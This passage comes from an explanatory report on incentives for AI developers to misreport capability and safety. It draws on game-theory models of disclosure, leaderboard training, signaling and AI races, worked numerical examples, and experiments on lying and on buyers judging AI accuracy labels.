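| Both | −4 | −1.6 | 2.6 |

The public report is still biased, but it is closer to the truth than either private report, and the developer gains far less from misreporting. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies speakers who can make any claim without direct penalty, and finds that adding a second audience can make a speaker's claims to the first either more or less credible.

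Subversion is easy to produce in this model. A developer with no reason to mislead its hospital customers would report honestly if only they read the report. If regulators read it too, the developer understates by 5.6 points to everyone, and the hospitals get worse information. Two audiences that want the same thing also increase the distortion. If customers and investors each react at +10, the developer overstates by 8 points in a joint report and by 4 in a private one. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* provides some experimental support for the general idea. Adding a second audience changed what senders communicated in the way the theory predicts, and departures from the theory tended to disappear as participants gained experience.

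Confidential reports to regulators may have security benefits, but they also let a developer tell each audience whatever benefits the developer. A regulator can guard against this by comparing the confidential report with what the developer tells investors. In the example, the two would differ by 9.6 points.

### Showing strength to rivals, or hiding it

A developer gains by overstating its capability if a strong competitor would make its rivals give up. If they would speed up instead, it gains by understating. Economists have studied this choice in patent races, in which firms compete to make a discovery first. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) reports an earlier finding that firms compete hardest when they are close together. This suggests that a developer far ahead should show its lead, while one that is narrowly ahead should hide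 it.

Song and Zhao also list motives for disclosure that they take from research on patents. A firm may publish partial results to signal its strength and commitment, or to persuade cautious competitors to leave. It may also publish defensively, because an invention that is already public is harder for a rival to patent.

In Song and Zhao's model, two firms work on a first stage of research that may turn out to be impossible. A firm that solves it can disclose the solution and claim a prize, but its rival can then use the solution to compete for a second prize. If the firm keeps quiet, it can work on the second stage alone, at the risk that the rival also solves the first stage and takes half of the first prize. Firms disclose early successes, hide later ones, and quit if they have had no success for long enough. They hide later successes because a rival that has found nothing will soon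 quit, and disclosure would keep it in the race. In one numerical example, a firm discloses a success before time 0.10, hides one between 0.10 and 0.29, and quits at 0.29 if it has found nothing.

In the model, firms disclose early successes only if the second prize is not too large; otherwise they hide everything. At the success rates in the example, they would have no reason to disclose if the second prize were more than twice the first. If most of the prize in AI goes to whoever first builds some final system, developers should be secretive from the start. They plainly aren't, perhaps partly because they can publish a benchmark score without revealing the method behind it, which firms in the model can't do.

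Developers can also claim strength they lack. Paarporn and Brown (2022), in *Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games*, study a contest in which two players spread resources over several battlefields, and whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it. The first player has either a large or a small budget, which its rival can't see. The first player sends a signal about its budget, and the rival then decides how much to spend. The best signaling policy for the first player is the one most likely to keep the rival from competing at all, and in some cases this policy nearly doubles the first player's payoff.

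Suppose the first player's budget is 1.2 with a probability of 40 per cent and 0.5 otherwise. The battlefields are worth 1 in total, and the rival pays 0.6 per unit of resources. According to Paarporn and Brown's formulas, the rival stays out if it expects a budget of at least 0.83. With no signal, it expects the average of 0.78, so it competes. But suppose the first player claims to be strong whenever it is, and also 73 per cent of the time when it is weak. Its average budget when it claims strength is then 0.83. The rival therefore stays out whenever it hears the claim, which is 84 per cent of the time, even though it knows how often the claim is false.

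The bluff works only if the first player can commit to its policy in advance. Without that commitment, a weak player would always claim to be strong, the average behind the claim would fall back to 0.78, and the rival would compete. A developer can rarely commit to a policy for its own press releases, so boasting probably deters rivals less than it does in the model. Paarporn and Brown also assume that a strong player never pretends to be weak, which may be wrong for a developer near a capability threshold.

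### Training for the leaderboard

A developer can raise its score without publishing a false number by training its model for the test. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models this as a game. The benchmark's designer first decides how to test models, including whether to give every model the same extra training on the benchmark's type of task beforehand. The developers see this decision, then simultaneously choose how much training of that kind to add themselves. Each developer receives a reward that depends on its rank, minus the cost of its extra training. Developers know how capable each other's models are, but the designer sees only the scores.

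Chen and colleagues assume that:

- each further unit of training costs at least as much as the last;
- with equal training, the more capable model scores higher;
- extra training raises scores by less and less until they level off;
- a weaker model doesn't find it easier to catch up as the target score rises.

They used Qwen2.5, a family of language models, to test the assumptions about scores, with model size as a stand-in for capability. The results fitted the assumptions.

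The game can settle only at a Nash equilibrium, where no developer would gain by changing its own training while the others kept theirs the same. Chen and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium where developers don't choose at random, nobody does extra training and the ranking is correct. But no such equilibrium exists if some developer can overtake the model just above it for less than the higher rank is worth.

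Suppose first place is worth 100 and second place 40, and the weaker of two developers can take the lead by spending 10 on training for the test. If neither trains for the test, the weaker one can spend 10 to gain 60. The stronger one then trains a little and retakes the lead, so the weaker one would have done better to spend nothing. But if the weaker one stops, the stronger one has no reason to keep training either, and the weaker one can overtake it again. If overtaking required spending 70, neither would train for the test, because the gain is only 60. The temptation to train for the test is greatest when scores are close together, as on a benchmark that every leading model has nearly solved or one on which all of them do badly.

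The designer can train every model on the task before testing it, so that one model needs far more extra training to overtake another. Once all the models are near the level where training stops helping, a little more makes almost no difference. On Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking of the Qwen2.5 models. Chen and colleagues estimate that after all the models had been trained for 3,000 steps, changing the ranking would take at least 384,668 extra steps. That number comes from curves fitted to the results, so it is only a rough indication that a great many steps would be needed.

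The remedy has drawbacks. It requires computing power, and it partly measures how well a model learns the task during the evaluation, which customers may not care about. Developers would also have to let the designer train their models. The game leaves out noisy scores and developers' uncertainty about one another.

When a developer trains its model for a test, the model does get the published score. An auditor who repeated the test would get the same result, so a ban on false statements would not prevent the practice. The score misleads only if readers take it as a measure of general ability, as most people reading a leaderboard do. In the equation r = x + d·m + e, x is then general ability, and the points gained by training for the test belong in m if the developer added the training to raise the score above what general ability would produce. Chen and colleagues stress that such training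 need not be a sign of cheating, because the benchmark rewards it.

Developers can also try to influence the benchmark. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that a firm can improve its apparent standing by affecting which capabilities a test includes, which failures it ignores and when it drops unfavourable questions. This incentive grows as more depends on the scores and as the design becomes easier for outsiders to influence. Regulations that rely on benchmark scores therefore make control of the benchmarks more valuable. Chen and colleagues' remedy assumes a designer that wants the correct ranking, so it does not protect against such influence.

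### Signals of good intent

A developer can earn trust and put off regulation by overstating safety, even without reporting a false test result. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, considers all the ways developers signal that their work benefits society, such as ethical principles, fairness scores and agreement to outside audits. Rosenstock argues that these signals mean something only if developers that send them reliably behave differently from those that don't.

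A signal is easy to fake if a developer can send it without doing what it stands for. Rosenstock compares two signals from nature. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it is hard to catch, and a slow gazelle can't copy the leap. Poisonous frogs have bright colours, but harmless frogs can have them too. A published set of ethical principles is more like the frog's colours. Its writers may be sincere, but readers can't infer much from that about what the company will do when following the principles becomes expensive.

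A signal that can be faked can still be informative if it costs dishonest developers more than honest ones. Suppose that being trusted is worth 20 to any developer. A statement of principles costs 1, so careful and careless developers both publish one, and readers can't tell them apart. Giving outside testers full access costs a careful developer 5 and a careless one 30, because the testers would find the careless developer's problems. Only the careful developer agrees, so readers can tell which is which. If access cost the careful developer 25, perhaps because of the risk to trade secrets, it would refuse too. Rules that lower the cost of access for honest developers may therefore do as much good as appeals for more openness.

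True signals can also mislead, as when a developer publishes only its good results. Rosenstock notes that this is so common in business that people don't usually call it deception. It works because readers expect a fair selection of what the developer knows. A developer can exploit the same expectation by discussing the doubts about a risk at length and the evidence for it only briefly.

If readers were deceived often enough, they would stop believing the signal. Rosenstock gives several reasons why deception can persist anyway. Small distortions are easy to miss, especially when terms are vague. Readers who rarely meet a serious lie may do better to keep trusting and accept an occasional loss. Developers also know much more than their readers, and can make a commercial claim look like disinterested research by publishing it through academic channels. These reasons all apply to safety claims,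 which use vague terms such as "robust" and "aligned".

### The dispute over exaggerated danger

Critics also accuse developers of exaggerating how dangerous their models are. They argue that warning that a model is very good at hacking also advertises its abilities and builds support for rules that large companies can afford more easily than smaller rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, whose criticism of scheming tests appears above, accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its favour. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported exempting firms with annual revenue below $500 million from California's SB 53.

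Amodei's reply answers the claim about start-ups fairly well, but it leaves open whether a rule could help Anthropic against larger competitors. A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. The critics' argument is also incomplete, because a motive to exaggerate is not evidence of exaggeration, and a company may profit from a true warning. To show that a warning was overstated, critics would need evidence that the model is less dangerous than its developer claimed.

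Until such a test is available, readers can ask what a developer gave up when it issued a warning. A developer that warns of a danger and sells the model anyway has given up little, and the warning may have gained it customers. One that holds back a product it could have sold has given up revenue, which is harder to explain as marketing. Even that isn't conclusive, because a developer might delay a product that wasn't ready and say that it did so for safety.

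### What holds developers back

Reputation restrains a developer most when it deals with the same readers repeatedly and they can find out the truth. Rosenstock describes a model, developed with O'Connor, in which players who break off cooperation can apologise, sometimes insincerely. Cooperation can still evolve if apologies lower the apologiser's payoff or are hard to fake, but only if the same players meet often enough and some are willing to take the first risk. Business customers, who use a developer's AI model every day, come close to meeting these conditions. Someone who reads a claim about bioweapons risk may never learn whether it was true, so reputation discourages overstating capability more than it discourages understating danger. Reputation also matters less to a developer that needs money now and may not survive long enough to benefit from a good one.

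Leaks by staff act like an unscheduled audit. If 20 employees know that a report is false, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. If exposure brings a penalty of 15 for each point of misreporting, and β = 10, the developer would overstate by about 1.5 points instead of 4. If only three employees know, the chance of a leak is about 6 per cent and the developer would overstate by about 3.6 points. The developer therefore has an incentive to choose kinds of misreporting that few people would recognise. Twenty people may notice an invented score, but a tester who stops early because the budget has run out may not know that a manager kept the budget small on purpose.

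Outside testers catch overstated capability more easily than understated capability. They can show that a reported score for a dangerous skill is too low only by getting a higher score from the model than the developer did, and they usually have less time with the model and know less about it.

Legal risk is greatest for specific false statements, since a court can compare a number with the records behind it. An omission or a vague assurance is harder to challenge. The law can also encourage a developer to overstate danger. A company selling shares has good reason to list every conceivable risk, because investors who lose money may sue if it failed to warn them, while few will sue because it warned of a disaster that never happened.

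## What false or hidden information does to a race between developers

Developers in a race decide how careful to be based partly on what they know about their competitors, and much of that comes from the competitors' own reports. Economists and political scientists have modelled what happens to a race when this knowledge is missing, late or imprecise. These models don't let a developer lie, so the effect of a lie must be inferred by giving one developer in the model a false number and working out how it would act on it.

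### What rivals know and how much they risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − h to each loser, where h is the enmity between the teams. With an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

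Precautions lower a team's score by at most one point, so when μ is 2, differences in capability can be twice as large as the most a team could gain by skipping precautions.

If teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × h to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n when there are n teams. The two effects balance at s = μ/(hn).

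If each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses a safety level of s = c/(hn − h + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The top team chooses s = Δ/h, up to a maximum of 1, because if it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it. If the top two teams are exactly level, neither takes any precautions.

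For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, μ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns. In the left column, making capabilities public raises the risk. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, so both teams must be weak for the race to be dangerous. When everything is public, the winner is reckless if the runner-up is close behind, which is more likely than both teams being weak when capabilities vary widely. In the right column, a lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety if capabilities are public. A team that knows only its own capability cannot be completely safe, because it would need a capability of 1.5 and the maximum is 1.

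The number of competitors can matter more than what they know. With five teams instead of two, the risks in the left column become 60, 67 and 67 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams might do well to keep their knowledge secret when enmity is high, though they acknowledge that secrecy also makes agreements harder to reach. Their model includes hidden information but not false information. A team that doesn't know its rival's capability still knows the range it is drawn from, so no team is systematically wrong.

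### When openness makes a race safer

The best team always wins in that model, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption for a race between two states. Their winner is partly a matter of luck:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−δ × lead))

The lead is the difference between the two scores, and δ measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 per cent of the time if δ is 1, 65 per cent if δ is 6, and 88 per cent if δ is 20. As δ grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still looking for an approach that works, and high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one.

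When capabilities are public, rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close together and drop their precautions. The second effect can be stronger in a decisive race. As the race becomes less decisive and luck matters more, even level rivals have little to gain from recklessness, and those that can see each other's capabilities become more careful much faster than those that can't. In the paper's worked example, with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, publishing capabilities lowers the risk when δ, the decisiveness of the race, is below 6 and raises it when δ is above 6.

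Openness stops helping at 6 in that example, but it does almost no harm even in the most decisive race possible. For that race, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49 per cent at the same settings, whether capabilities are public or private.

Decisiveness can also change during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments knew much better what they had to do, and the United States was raising its spending sharply and paying relatively less attention to safety. On this account, openness does little harm early in a race but makes competitors speed up near the end, when everyone can see how much work remains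 and how close the others are to finishing. But by 1942 the United States was also at war with Germany, and enmity alone could explain much of the change.

States in this model may lack information, but the information they have is true. But if the model is right, a developer could start a sprint without saying anything false about its own capability. It would only have to convince its rivals that the finish is near and the route to it is known, because that would raise their estimate of decisiveness.

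### A false lead, a hidden lead

Suppose two developers have published their capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. Under the formulas for a fully decisive race, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the follower chooses (1 − 0.5) × 0.2/0.5 = 0.2. Their scores are then equal, and the leader wins because ties go to the leader. The leader's payoff is 0.4 and the follower's is 0.2.

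Suppose one developer lies about the gap between the two. The other believes the lie and acts on it, and the liar, knowing the true gap, chooses its best response. No published result covers this case, so the numbers come from extending the model.

| Lie | Gap the rival believes | Winner | Winner's safety | Liar's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | Leader | 0.4 | – |
| Leader overstates | 0.4 | Leader | 0.6 | 0.6, up from 0.4 |
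| Leader understates | 0.1 | Leader | 0.3 | 0.3, down from 0.4 |
| Follower overstates | 0.1 | Leader | 0.2 | 0.1, down from 0.2 |
| Follower understates | 0.3 | Follower | 0.4 | 0.4, up from 0.2 |
| Follower claims to be 0.5 ahead | 0.5, in the follower's favour | Follower | 0.3 | 0.3, up from 0.2 |

The race becomes safer when the leader exaggerates its strength. The follower thinks it has little chance and raises its own safety to 0.4, which lets the leader be more careful and still win. A follower that exaggerates slightly still loses, and it makes the race more dangerous because the worried leader cuts its safety to 0.2. A follower wins if it exaggerates enough to make the real leader give up. It also wins if it hides its strength, because the leader relaxes and the follower overtakes it.

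The result holds only if the rival believes the leader's claim, so it doesn't show that leaders should exaggerate their leads. If the follower instead assumes that every lead is half what the leader reports, an honest leader with a true lead of 0.2 is in the same position as one that understated its lead, and its safety level is 0.3 instead of 0.4. When exaggeration is common enough that followers discount claims this way, honest leaders have to race harder.

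Exaggerating a lead can also backfire, as it did for the Soviet Union. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet leadership hoped that the United States would believe it was far behind and back down. The US Air Force did think that the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the United States responded by building faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

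Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that the Soviet Union never backed up its claims, so the race remained one of hidden capabilities, in which states that think they are weak take the biggest risks. Another explanation is that a missile race has no finishing line, so a country that falls behind has no reason to give up. An AI developer's rival may quit if it expects one winner to take everything and seems hopelessly behind, but it is more likely to speed up if it expects to go on selling models for years.

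Hidden leads look better in the historical cases than in the table. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that its rivals started no programmes of their own because they didn't know how far behind they were. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space. President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, then sped up the American satellite programme, which succeeded four months later. But the researchers chose the four or five cases to illustrate a model, and South Africa's neighbours may have had other reasons for not building a bomb.

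South Africa also issued no report for its rivals to misread. A developer that stays silent leaves its rivals with their own rough estimates, while one that falsely reports a small lead gives them reason to think the race is close. Close races are the dangerous ones in these models, so understating a lead could do more harm than keeping it secret.

### News that arrives late

The models so far have a single round, so nobody can react to anyone else's choice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can each change their speed at any moment, to any value between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed pace g, and firms that keep to that pace run no risk. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, there is a constant or growing chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate a and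 shrink with its rival's at a rate b, where a is larger than b.

The firms can agree to advance at pace g, with the threat that both will race forever if either breaks the agreement. But a firm's internal progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, after a lag L. A firm that secretly goes to full speed gains 1 − g on its rival in each unit of time, so by the time the rival finds out, the first firm's internal progress is ahead by L(1 − g). The rival can then match its speed but can't close the gap.

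Whether the agreement holds depends on how dangerous it is to race. If the hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time) is below (1 − g)(a − b), restraint fails however short the lag, because racing forever is more profitable. If the hazard is at least (1 − g)a, restraint can survive any lag. Between these two values, restraint can survive only up to a maximum lag, L*, at which secretly racing is as profitable as keeping the agreement. These limits are for a constant hazard. If the hazard grows as the firms get further ahead of safety, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* uses a kind of average instead and adds a condition on how high the hazard can go.

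Take a = 2, b = 1, a pace of g = 0.5, a constant hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. The two limits are then 0.5 and 1, so the hazard is in the middle range. Keeping the agreement is worth 0.40 for each unit of current profit. The value of cheating is

0.417 − 0.072 × exp(−2.4L)

That comes to 0.38 with a lag of 0.3, so the firms keep the agreement, but with a lag of 1 it rises to 0.41 and they don't. The longest lag at which they keep it is about 0.61, by which time a cheating firm has a lead of 0.30. The units of time are arbitrary, so these lags can't be read as months.

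This model assumes that information can be late but is never false. Deliberate understatement would work like a longer lag. Suppose that firms see each other's reports after 0.3 units of time and ignore discrepancies of up to 0.2 points of capability because tests are noisy. A cheat departs from the agreed path at 0.5 points per unit of time, so understating its capability can hide the cheating for another 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 units. The total delay of 0.7 exceeds the limit of 0.61, so the agreement fails. If the firms reduced the tolerance to 0.1, the delay would be 0.5 and the agreement would hold, but honest firms would be more likely to set off a race through measurement error alone.

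Overstating progress can also undermine an agreement to slow down. If a firm keeps to the agreed pace but boasts to investors that it is further along, a rival that believes the boast will think the firm is cheating and start to race. Such an agreement would therefore give firms a new reason not to boast.

### Transparency and trust

Fudenberg and Koh also studied a harsher situation in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where firms can only race or stop for good. A disaster can happen only while at least one firm is still advancing. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if its rival stops too. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because each knows that its rival will follow if it stops.

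If news that a firm has stopped reaches its rival slowly, the firm falls behind while the rival keeps racing, and the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the news takes a random time to arrive, and in their example, racing forever is a possible outcome when the average delay is above 15 units of time. Shorter delays rule that out, but each firm still prefers to stop second, so both keep going for a while and the technology goes further than it would with instant news. As the delay gets shorter, the average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion.

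Then they add distrust. A firm's rival may be reasonable, or it may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. With an average delay of 2, their formulas give these values per unit of current profit:

| What happens to the firm | Value |
|---|---|
| It and its rival stop together | 10.0 |
| It waits for news that its rival has stopped, then stops | 5.5 |
| It stops first, and a reasonable rival follows on hearing of it | 3.2 |
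| Both race forever | 1.2 |
| It stops, and its rival never does | 0.7 |

Suppose both firms plan to stop on the same day. A firm that stops as planned gets 10 if its rival is reasonable and 0.7 if it isn't. A firm that waits for confirmation gets 5.5 if its rival is reasonable and 1.2 if it isn't. Stopping as planned is better if the firm thinks there is at least a 9 per cent chance that its rival is reasonable. Without a plan, a firm would stop first only if it thought the chance was at least about 17 per cent. Below 9 per cent, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between 9 and 17 per cent, the firms may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects. Above 17 per cent, two reasonable firms become less likely to race forever as the chance rises. If each puts the chance at 50 per cent, the probability that they race forever is at most 4.4 per cent.

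The pattern in these percentages is more useful than their encouragingly low values, which come from an example where stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing.

Faster news makes it safer to stop first, because a reasonable rival follows sooner. It also makes waiting to check less harmful to the firm that waits, which tempts firms to break a plan to stop together. If each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is reasonable, they can still agree to stop on the same day when the average delay is 3. If the delay falls below about 2.3, the temptation to wait becomes too strong, and both race to disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56. A modest improvement in monitoring between firms that distrust each other could therefore do harm. When a firm is deciding whether to stop first, faster news can make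 up for less trust, and more trust can make up for slower news, but a joint stop requires more trust as news gets faster.

In this model, news of a stop arrives late but is never false. If firms could falsely announce a stop, they would have a reason to do so. With the same numbers and an average delay of 2, a firm that falsely announces a stop, keeps racing until its rival has stopped, and then really stops gets about 4.4, compared with 3.2 for honestly stopping first. This assumes that the rival believes the announcement and the lying firm can see at once when its rival stops. The extra gain comes from not falling behind during the delay. Two firms that understood this would have good reason to ignore each other's announcements and would go back to racing, even though both would rather stop.

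### Overstated safety

An overstated safety claim can make a rival more careful, depending on what the rival infers from it. If a developer says it is taking great care, its rival can infer that the developer will be slower and that it would be less of a disaster if the developer won. Both are reasons for the rival to take more care itself.

The formulas of Emery-Xu and colleagues can be used to make a rough estimate of this effect, although developers in their model don't announce safety levels. With two equally capable developers, an enmity of 1 and a decisiveness of 4, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. If one falsely claims a level of 0.8 and its rival believes it, the rival raises its own level to 0.67. The liar then does best at 0.59, which is below its claim but above the level it would have chosen in an honest race, because it faces less competitive pressure from its rival. The probability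 of disaster falls from 50 to about 38 per cent.

This is another case in which a lie makes the race safer as long as rivals believe it. That conclusion leaves out the lie's effects on everyone outside the race, such as customers who use the model more freely than they should and regulators who decide not to step in. A rival that later discovers the truth may also trust the developer less than if the developer had never made the claim.

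A developer may instead say, or imply, that the technology isn't very dangerous. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* both firms know the hazard exactly. But if one firm's reassuring test results led the other to believe the hazard was 0.6 when it was really 0.9, the longest lag the other would tolerate before it preferred to cheat would fall from 0.61 to 0.09. If it believed the hazard was below 0.5, it would race however quickly it could see what its rival was doing. Overstating safety here makes the race more dangerous for both firms, including the one that did it.

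System cards usually mix claims about a developer's care with claims about what models like its own can do. When a developer reports that its model stayed below a threshold for dangerous capability, a rival can read the report either way. A rival that builds similar systems by similar methods seems more likely to read it as a claim about what such models can do, since what is true of one company's model is probably roughly true of the other's. If so, overstating safety is more likely to speed up rivals than to calm them.

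The loser of a race can also cause a disaster, so Emery-Xu and colleagues let the overall risk depend partly on the loser's precautions. If the winner's and loser's precautions affect the risk equally, enmity is 0.9 and nobody knows anyone's capability, each state takes 45 per cent fewer precautions than it would if only the winner's mattered, unless the race was safe enough for full precautions to begin with. Each state's precautions slow only itself, but its rival shares the benefit. A developer in such a race is exposed to its rival's carelessness whoever wins, so a rival's false claim of safety hides a risk the developer would want to know about.

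### True warnings that nobody believes

A developer that discovers a danger may want to warn its rivals, but they may doubt the warning because they know the developer would gain if they slowed down.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new kind of model is seriously dangerous, and only the developer that built it knows whether it is. An honest developer warns others only if the danger is real, while an opportunistic one always does. If rivals think half of developers are opportunists, a warning raises their estimate of the danger from 20 per cent to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33 per cent. If they would slow down only at 40 per cent or more, they do not slow down even when the warning is true. If they thought only a fifth of developers were opportunists, the same warning would raise their estimate to 56 per cent and they would slow down.

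A firm's rival can have reason to doubt its warnings even when the firm means well. In the example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, an agreement to slow down can survive any lag if the hazard is above 1. A firm that sincerely wants both sides to slow down therefore has a reason to describe a hazard of 0.9 as 1.1, and its rival, knowing this, has grounds to discount what it says.

A developer can make its warning more believable by acting on it. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops while its rival races on gets a payoff of 0.7 instead of 1.2, so an opportunist that hoped to race ahead would lose by stopping. But an honest firm would lose by stopping too, and is likely to lose more the less its rivals trust it. It would lose less by showing rivals the evidence, except where the evidence would also help attackers.

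### Capability and conduct

The models give different results on whether knowledge makes a race safer, largely because they cover different kinds of knowledge. In the work of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, rivals learn how capable each other are. Nobody in the model can change those capabilities, so rivals can use the knowledge only to judge whether recklessness would benefit them. In the two models by Fudenberg and Koh, rivals learn what the others are doing, so they can reward restraint and punish cheating. Faster news therefore usually helps, except when firms barely trust each other.

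The models also differ on the effect of a large gap in capability. In the single-round models with public capabilities, a wide gap calms the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of when states deploy risky technologies, finds a similar effect under some conditions. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the one behind doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that earlier work by Stafford and colleagues found that a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high. And in the cooperative equilibrium of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firm that is behind always races until it catches up, however large the gap, so an exaggerated lead wouldn't discourage it.

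The effect of a false capability claim depends on how hostile the rivals are and whether the trailing developer would ever give up, and there is little agreement about either for AI companies. The case against lying about conduct is stronger. In these models, restraint is worthwhile only because other developers will notice and respond, and a developer that secretly speeds up or pretends to have stopped undermines that.

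A published capability score shows rivals whether a developer is keeping to an agreed pace, but also how close they are to overtaking it. An outside evaluator with access to the developer's internal models could withhold the score and confirm only that the developer has kept to the agreement.

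## Experiments on honesty, disclosure and racing

The models above assume that developers misreport as much as is in their interest. Economists have tested that assumption on ordinary people, usually in experiments with dice, and found that people lie much less than they could without being caught.

### Lying for money

In the standard experiment, a person rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives more money for a higher one. The experimenter can't tell whether any particular person lied, but a large honest group would report each number about a sixth of the time. If 600 people report 200 sixes, about 100 of those sixes are probably false.

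*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On a scale where 0 is what an honest group would earn on average and 1 is what a group would earn if everyone claimed the best outcome, the average was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. For example, if honest people would earn 50 cents on average and people who always claimed the best outcome would earn a dollar, a result of 0.234 means participants would earn about 62 cents.

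Higher stakes made almost no difference to how much people lied, although the most a person could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars. People who reported more than once claimed less, if anything. Many lies were also partial. In nearly all the experiments with six outcomes, people reported the second-best outcome more than the one-sixth of the time expected by chance, so some of them lied without claiming the best one.

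To find out why people hold back from lying, Abeler and colleagues ran experiments with more than 1,600 participants. In one, people drew from an urn in which either 10 or 60 per cent of the draws earned the higher payment. The share of people who lied about a low draw was almost 30 percentage points larger when high draws were common. A person who claims a high draw looks less suspicious when most draws are high. A dislike of lying alone can't explain the difference, because the lie is the same in both cases.

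In another experiment, a computer made the draw, so the researchers could later see who had lied. People lied less, even though the procedure was designed to reassure them that lying would have no consequences. The tests ruled out all but two of the explanations that Abeler and colleagues considered, and both of these combine a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest.

In the model of reports, as in Kartik's work, the cost of lying, k, depends only on how far the report is from the truth. The experiments suggest that it also depends on how suspicious the report looks. If developers are like the participants, they will find it easier to falsely claim a near-perfect score once several competitors have near-perfect scores, and giving outsiders access to the evidence might discourage lying even without a penalty.

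Abeler and colleagues led some participants to expect more lying from others, and this had no detectable effect on what they reported. These experiments didn't test commercial competition, so a developer may still inflate its scores to keep up with competitors that inflate theirs.

Reporting a die roll is very different from writing a system card. The experiments deliberately leave out audits and competitors. Each participant also knows the exact truth and has to state a plain falsehood to gain anything. An AI tester can pick a flattering setting without stating a falsehood, and someone who would never report a four as a six might be quite comfortable picking that setting. The method for detecting lies doesn't carry over to AI either, because it relies on knowing how often a fair die lands on six, and nobody knows how the true capabilities of AI models are distributed.

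### Buyers who cannot see quality

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, studied people who read claims about AI. They asked 330 participants to make 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or whether a skin image showed cancer. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned money for correct answers.

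Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 15 per cent. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and for a third of the bad ones. These bad systems did well on a test but failed in use because of poor training data. A final group of 30 people saw both accuracy and data quality, which together identified the good systems with certainty.

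The accuracy label didn't make people use AI more often. It helped them choose better systems, but the benefit shrank as bad systems became more common:

| Bad systems out of ten | Systems with a high accuracy label | Of these, bad | Chance that a system with a high label is right | Extra correct answers per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 65% | 0.8 |
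| 9 | 4 | 3 | 34% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

In the worst market, even a buyer who always chose a system with a high label would usually have picked a bad one. People could expect to get about 55 per cent of answers right on their own, so they would have done better without the systems, but many used them anyway.

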